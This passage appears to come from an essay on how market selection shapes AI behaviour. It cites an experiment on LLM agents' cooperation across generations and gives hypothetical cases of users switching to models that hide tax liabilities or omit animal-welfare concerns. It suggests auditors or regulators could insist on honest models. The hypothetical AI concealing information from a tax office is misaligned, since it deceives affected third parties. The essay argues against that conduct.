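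Selection doesn't always reduce cooperation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-paid half of the agents survived each generation and advised their successors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, so what developers had put into the models affected the outcome under the same competitive pressure.

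Someone other than the user can choose the model. The plumber gains £1,000 by switching to a bookkeeper that keeps quiet, but the tax office loses it. The office could accept returns only from models that an independent auditor had found to be honest. The plumber would then gain nothing by switching, just as selfish people gain nothing from an unconstrained AI when everyone refuses to deal with it. The case of the farmer who wants cheaper pig sheds is harder, because both he and his customers save money if he switches to a model that doesn't mention the pigs. A supermarket or a legislature could insist on a model that mentions them, but someone would first have to persuade it to care about the pigs.
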